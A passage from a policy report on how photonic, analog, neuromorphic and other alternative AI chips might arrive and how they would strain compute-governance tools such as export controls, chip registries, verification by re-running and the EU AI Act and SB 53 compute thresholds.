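Some forecasts of AI progress put automated coding within a few years, while others put artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level ability across most intellectual work, around 2050. If the faster forecasts are right, the first systems with these abilities will almost certainly run on GPUs, TPUs and similar chips. If AGI takes until 2050, photonic and analog developers have about 24 years, twice as long as silicon photonics took in the table above.

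Capable AI could also help new hardware arrive sooner. It might write the compilers and routines that new chips lack, which would reduce what Peddie considers the largest obstacle. It might design circuits or find better ways to adapt models to analog noise. IEEE describes how machine learning could help predict a whole material's behaviour from simulations of its molecules, a task that would otherwise take several separate models.

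Fabrication limits how much time this saves. A wafer goes through hundreds of steps in order, which usually takes about three months or more. Suppose one round of development takes 12 months of design and programming, 4 months of fabrication and packaging, and 2 months of testing. If AI makes the design and programming ten times faster, the round shrinks from 18 months to 7.2, and four rounds take about 29 months instead of 72. Even if design and programming took no time, each round would still take six months.

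Better simulations could reduce the number of rounds of prototyping. Google's first TPU chips needed no corrections, but they used standard transistors, whose behaviour design software predicts well. IEEE says that simulation of emerging devices is only beginning, so developers of photonic and analog chips still have to learn much from physical prototypes. They may also need to test how a memory cell drifts over several years. Engineers can heat the cell to speed up its ageing, but they have to check that heat causes the same changes as time does. New production lines also take years to build and equip.

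Nvidia can use the same AI tools, so its GPUs would probably improve faster too. Automated programming might still help challengers more, because Nvidia's lead in software comes largely from years of programmers' work. Digital in-memory chips would benefit most, since ordinary factories can already make them and established design software can simulate them. AI would help superconducting computers less, because their developers still need dense memory and new production lines.

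### Estimates by technology

The ranges below assume that the technology succeeds. For inference on photonic and analog chips, the early estimate assumes that a company reaches 0.1% of the market in 2028, and the late estimate assumes that this takes until about 2037. Both assume that the market share then doubles every year. The other dates are looser judgements.

| Technology | Niche product | 10% of AI inference | Frontier training | Main evidence |
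|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital in-memory | On sale | 2030s, sooner if a large cloud company adopts it | Possible in the 2030s | d-Matrix's products, NorthPole's 8-billion-weight test, the TPU's history |
| Photonic | 2026–2028 | Mid-2030s to mid-2040s | 2040s or later | Processors from 2025, company targets, the history of silicon photonics |
| Analog in-memory | On sale for small devices | Mid-2030s to mid-2040s | No basis for a date | IBM's chips, simulations of language models, worn-out cells in training |
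| Spiking neuromorphic | On sale for sensors | 2040s or later | No basis for a date | Small market, poor fit with dense models, GESDA's 25-year forecast |
| Superconducting | 2030s | 2040s or later | 2040s or later | Small test chips, no dense memory |
| Reversible | 2030s | No basis for a date | No basis for a date | Test chip that cut energy use by a factor of 1.4 to 1.8 |
| Probabilistic | 2027 to early 2030s | No basis for a date | No basis for a date | Extropic's plans, mostly simulated results |
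| Quantum | Around 2030 for scientific problems | Not expected | Not expected | Company roadmaps, slow loading of data |
| Living neurons and DNA | On sale to researchers (neurons) | Not expected | Not expected | Very low data rates, short-lived cells, slow reactions |

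## Would compute governance survive a shift away from GPUs?

A shift away from GPUs would weaken some tools of compute governance much more than others. Export controls would weaken most if older factories could make competitive AI chips. A large fall in energy use would mainly make data centres harder to find. Analog hardware would make it hard for regulators to count operations and for inspectors to repeat results.

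### What each tool assumes

- Supply-chain controls: competitive AI hardware needs a step that only a few firms can perform.
- Chip registries and location checks: regulators know who makes AI chips, and each chip can prove its identity. To check a chip's location, a server at a known place times the chip's signed reply. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a reply that takes 10 milliseconds for the round trip comes from at most about 1,000 kilometres away.
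- Mechanisms built into chips: manufacturers cooperate, and a digital circuit can observe the chip's work.
- Detection of large data centres: AI on a large scale needs a big site and a lot of electricity.
- Legal thresholds: developers can count operations, and more operations usually produce a more capable model.
- Verification by re-running: an inspector who repeats part of a training run gets nearly the same result.

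The table shows whether these assumptions would hold under four changes if the new hardware could compete with GPUs. No alternative has yet been shown to do so for frontier training.

| Tool | Chips from older lines | 10 to 100 times less energy | Good only for inference | Results vary from run to run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain controls | Much weaker | Hold if the suppliers stay the same | Still limit training | Hold |
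| Registries and location checks | Weaker, with more makers to track | Weaker, because smaller sites matter more | Weaker, with more chips to track | Hold |
| Built-in mechanisms | Weaker, because new makers may omit them | Weaker, because monitoring costs relatively more | Hold | Identity checks hold, metering needs new rules |
| Detection of data centres | Often easier | Much weaker | Weaker, because work can be spread out | Holds |
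| Legal thresholds | Hold | Hold, but more developers can reach them | Partly hold | Unclear |
| Re-running | Holds | Easier, because repeats cost less | Holds for digital training | Much weaker |

### Less energy, smaller sites

The cluster of 20,000 H100s described at the start of this report draws more than 25 megawatts. If a new technology did the same work with a hundredth of the energy, the site would need about 250 kilowatts, roughly as much as an office building. Ansari notes that training the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. A hundredfold saving would reduce that to 1.5 kilowatts, about as much as a hair dryer uses.

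A saving that large is unlikely soon for a whole data centre. The biggest developers would probably also train larger models, so their sites would still draw many megawatts. Inspectors could then find the sites by monitoring power, but if they assumed the efficiency of a GPU when converting energy use into operations, their estimate could be 10 or 100 times too low.

Classifiers that recognise AI training would also need new data. Ansari reports that they have identified training with 95% accuracy in cooperative data centres, using signs such as power draw, network traffic and memory use. An in-memory chip would produce a different pattern because it rarely fetches weights.

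Built-in monitoring also increases power draw by a larger percentage on a chip that uses less energy. A 7-watt monitoring circuit adds 1% to the power draw of a 700-watt GPU, but it would double the power draw of a chip that did the same work with 7 watts.

### Inference chips in a training run

Hardware that can only run finished models could still do much of the computation needed to train new ones. Developers often have a model generate text or attempt problems, then train on the best results. Inference chips could do the generating while a smaller number of GPUs updated the weights.

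European rules partly cover this. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) explain how to estimate training compute under the EU AI Act. The estimate includes the computation used to generate synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible, so a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the computation for all 100. At two operations per weight per token, generating 10 trillion tokens with a 100-billion-weight model takes 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a fifth of the act's threshold for models that may pose systemic risk. But the guidelines exclude the computation used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data or to train a larger model that a smaller one learns from.

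### Why noisy hardware is hard to check by re-running

The researcher Yonadav Shavit described a way to verify training in 2023. In simplified form, it works as follows:

1. The developer regularly saves the model's weights and records the data used between one saved copy and the next.
2. An inspector picks one of these segments at random.
3. The inspector loads the first copy and repeats the training on trusted hardware.
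4. If the result matches the second copy, the developer's record of that segment is probably honest.

Even GPUs don't always give identical results when they repeat a calculation, because rounding makes the order of additions matter. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1. Developers can largely avoid this by fixing the order of operations, but that doesn't remove the thermal noise in an analog circuit, which is different every time.

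Small differences can also grow during training. If each step enlarged a difference by 1%, it would be about 21,000 times larger after 1,000 steps. A rounding difference of one part in 10 million would grow to only 0.2% in that time, but an analog error of 1% would become as large as the weights after about 460 steps. The actual growth rate depends on the model and the training method.

Checking shorter segments limits this growth. But if the weights exist only in analog cells, nobody can read or copy them exactly, and the corrections from a short segment may be too small for the inspector to distinguish from reading errors. The cells also drift, so even the original chip may behave differently a month later.

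The inspector therefore has to accept results that are only approximately right, which could let a dishonest developer hide secret training data. If honest results vary by 1% and the secret data shifts them by 0.1%, one comparison will not reveal the shift. The inspector would need to average about 900 segments to make the shift three times as large as the remaining random error, and this works only if the shift is always in the same, known direction. Repeating one segment many times helps less, because it averages out the inspector's noise but not the noise in the developer's original run.

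A hybrid chip would partly solve this problem if it converted the result of each analog multiplication into digital numbers. A trusted recorder could then save the inputs and outputs of randomly chosen multiplications, and the inspector could check each one separately, so errors would not build up. Petrie and Aarne propose a security processor with direct access to the data entering and leaving an accelerator, which might be adapted for this purpose. However, the processor would also need access to the data passing between layers, which an all-optical chip might never convert to digital form.

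Digital in-memory chips and NorthPole can repeat a calculation exactly, so they avoid the problem. Noise in analog chips could affect checks on inference sooner than checks on training, because analog inference is closer to market than analog training. If an inspector repeats a prompt to check which model a data centre runs, noise may change one word and then everything after it. The inspector can instead feed in the recorded answer and compare the probabilities of each next word, but would still have to allow for some error.

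### How the law counts operations

The EU AI Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations. *Article 3* of the act defines a floating-point operation as any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers, which have a scale that can vary, as in 3.2 × 10<sup>5</sup>. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the safety of frontier models, applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> "integer or floating-point operations", where an integer is a whole number.

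A literal reading of these definitions would have odd results:

| Training hardware | Operations that count in the EU | Operations that count in California |
|---|---|---|
| GPU with floating-point numbers | All | All |
| Digital chip with 8-bit integers | None of the integer operations | All |
| Spiking chip with integer weights | None of the integer operations | Additions triggered by spikes |
| Analog or optical chip | Only those in its digital circuits | Only those in its digital circuits |
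| Quantum computer | Only those on the ordinary computer that controls it | Only those on the ordinary computer that controls it |

The Commission's guidelines make the European gap smaller in practice. They refer to "GPUs or other hardware units" and count all operations equally, whatever their precision. Analog chips therefore don't need a bit length, as they do under American export rules. Developers may use any method that they believe is accurate to within 30%. The guidelines describe two:

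Hardware: C = N × L × H × U

Model: C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute. In the first formula, N is the number of chips, L the training time in seconds, H each chip's peak operations per second and U the share of that peak the chip achieves. In the second, which applies to ordinary large transformers, P is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens.

The second formula gives the same result on any hardware. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 17 trillion tokens takes about 1.02 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, just above the threshold, whether a GPU or a photonic chip does the multiplications. The first formula is less reliable for new hardware because it needs an agreed peak speed. The two ways of counting ACCEL's operations, for example, differed by a factor of 15, far outside the 30% margin.

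Neither formula works well if the training method changes too, because the same physical process can be counted as either below or above the threshold. In equilibrium propagation, described earlier, a circuit settles twice for each input. If each connection counts as one multiply-accumulate (MAC) each time the circuit settles, the model above takes 4 × P × D, or 6.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which is below the threshold. If the circuit takes nine rounds to settle, as Microsoft's optical computer does, and every round counts, the total is 6.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>, six times the threshold.

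Counting equivalent operations makes no sense for quantum computers. One operation on 84 qubits can change 2<sup>84</sup> amplitudes, or about 1.9 × 10<sup>25</sup>. If each change counted as an operation, a single step would exceed the European threshold.

The EU's threshold only creates a presumption of systemic risk. As a fallback, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its number of weights or the size of its dataset, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations*. A developer can also argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk. SB 53 gives regulators no similar power to designate a model below its threshold, so the definition of an operation matters more in California.

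### What researchers expect

Sastry and colleagues argued in 2024 that much better hardware would change AI development but would not necessarily make compute governance less important. They considered quantum computers distant and poorly suited to training, neuromorphic chips useful mainly for inference, and optical computing mostly speculative. Their judgements about quantum and neuromorphic computing still fit the evidence. Optical processors have since run small neural networks, but the technology has not advanced to training frontier models.

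Sastry and colleagues expect a few developers to stay ahead as long as larger training runs produce better models. Chip-based rules could therefore keep working for the frontier, even as cheaper hardware made them less effective against older capabilities. That would be a serious limitation if those capabilities were already dangerous. Sastry and colleagues also see no fundamental reason why people couldn't train models on many linked gaming GPUs. If people did, they say, governments may have to rely more on other tools.

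Lennart Heim, one of the paper's lead authors, estimated in a 2023 interview with Rob Wiblin (*Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*) that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably fewer than 30, were using more than 1,000 chips for months at a time. He suggested a registry of everyone with more than 5,000 chips, and saw cloud companies as a useful chokepoint because they can cut off a dangerous user. Much cheaper hardware would make both measures less useful by letting people do the same work with fewer chips or at home.

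Heim expects compute governance to give societies time before they have to defend themselves against widely available AI. Governments and large companies might use their more capable systems to detect and stop attacks. This would depend on defenders keeping their lead, and their systems might have to act faster than people could supervise them.

Kashif and colleagues call compute thresholds "inapplicable" to neuromorphic hardware, but their main example, NorthPole, is a poor one. It performs ordinary digital arithmetic, which a regulator can count. In their comparison, NorthPole produced about 73 times as many tokens per second per watt as an H100, but 16 NorthPole cards were serving 28 users while the GPU served one. Their argument is stronger for chips that keep learning after sale, because inspectors can't certify weights that keep changing.

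Ansari's taxonomy lists 20 hardware mechanisms, from cloud billing records to circuits that halt a chip. Its monitoring proposals are designed for digital accelerators and include no method for metering analog or optical work. One possible method is to count how often a chip's controller activates an analog array, with each use of a 256 by 256 array counting as 65,536 multiply-accumulate operations. This would not work for fixed optical elements like ACCEL's glass plates, which have no controller.

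### Rules that depend less on the type of chip

Regulators could set thresholds by capability instead of operations. The AI Act already defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, without mentioning hardware. But regulators can measure a model's capabilities only after at least some training, while developers can estimate the number of operations in advance. Capability tests can also miss abilities or go out of date. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* reports that the Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for capabilities but considers it the best one available for now. A reasonable compromise is to use operations as an early warning and capability tests for the final decision.

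The equivalent for chips would be a performance test, such as measuring how many tokens per second a system can generate with a standard model at a set accuracy. This would avoid arguments about bit lengths and optical operations. However, a manufacturer could use software to slow the chip during the test, and the standard model would need to be replaced regularly. Kashif and colleagues suggest reporting the energy used per answer, which is useful to buyers but is a poor measure of danger. For example, they cite about 0.0025 millijoules for Loihi 2 to recognise a handwritten digit, compared with 10–30 millijoules on GPUs, but recognising digits efficiently poses no obvious threat.

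The proposal for chips that learn is more promising. The chip would report the share of its weights that changed during a given period, so a sudden rise could reveal new training or tampering without exposing the weights. But this measure doesn't account for the size of each change, and a few large changes might matter more than many tiny ones.

Regular reviews would help keep any definition up to date. Sastry and colleagues recommend them for controlled technologies, and SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to its definitions every year from 2027. The Commission has promised to review its guidelines when necessary but has set no schedule. Frequent changes, however, make planning harder for companies and give lobbyists more chances to weaken the rules. A regulator could limit these problems by deciding in advance what would trigger a review, such as the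 first large language model trained mainly on analog hardware.

Governments could also monitor new suppliers by asking photonic foundries, makers of analog memory and large buyers to report their production and orders. This would be fairly cheap because there are few such companies today, and it would give warning before a technology spread. But foreign companies might not report, and the data would include trade secrets. Start-ups would also find detailed requirements harder to meet than Nvidia would. Kashif and colleagues warn that certification in each country could raise prices and reduce the number of suppliers, so a simple reporting duty above a certain sales volume would be better than a licence for every prototype.

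Standards for attestation would be most useful if governments and manufacturers agreed on them before alternative chips sold in large numbers. Older GPUs without new security features may remain useful for years, but a new technology would have no older chips to replace. Petrie and Aarne want their security system to work with different kinds of accelerator, and they warn that building it deeply into one design makes it harder to transfer to others. A separate processor between the accelerator and the network would be easier to reuse, although it could also be removed more easily.

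They treat a cost increase of about 1–2% as the most that developers would typically accept, or 5% if regulations required it. An early standard could also lock in a poor design, so at first it should cover only a chip's identity, its approved firmware and signatures that resist quantum attacks. Manufacturers that don't want foreign inspectors to check their chips could still ignore the standard, unless their customers or governments insisted on it.
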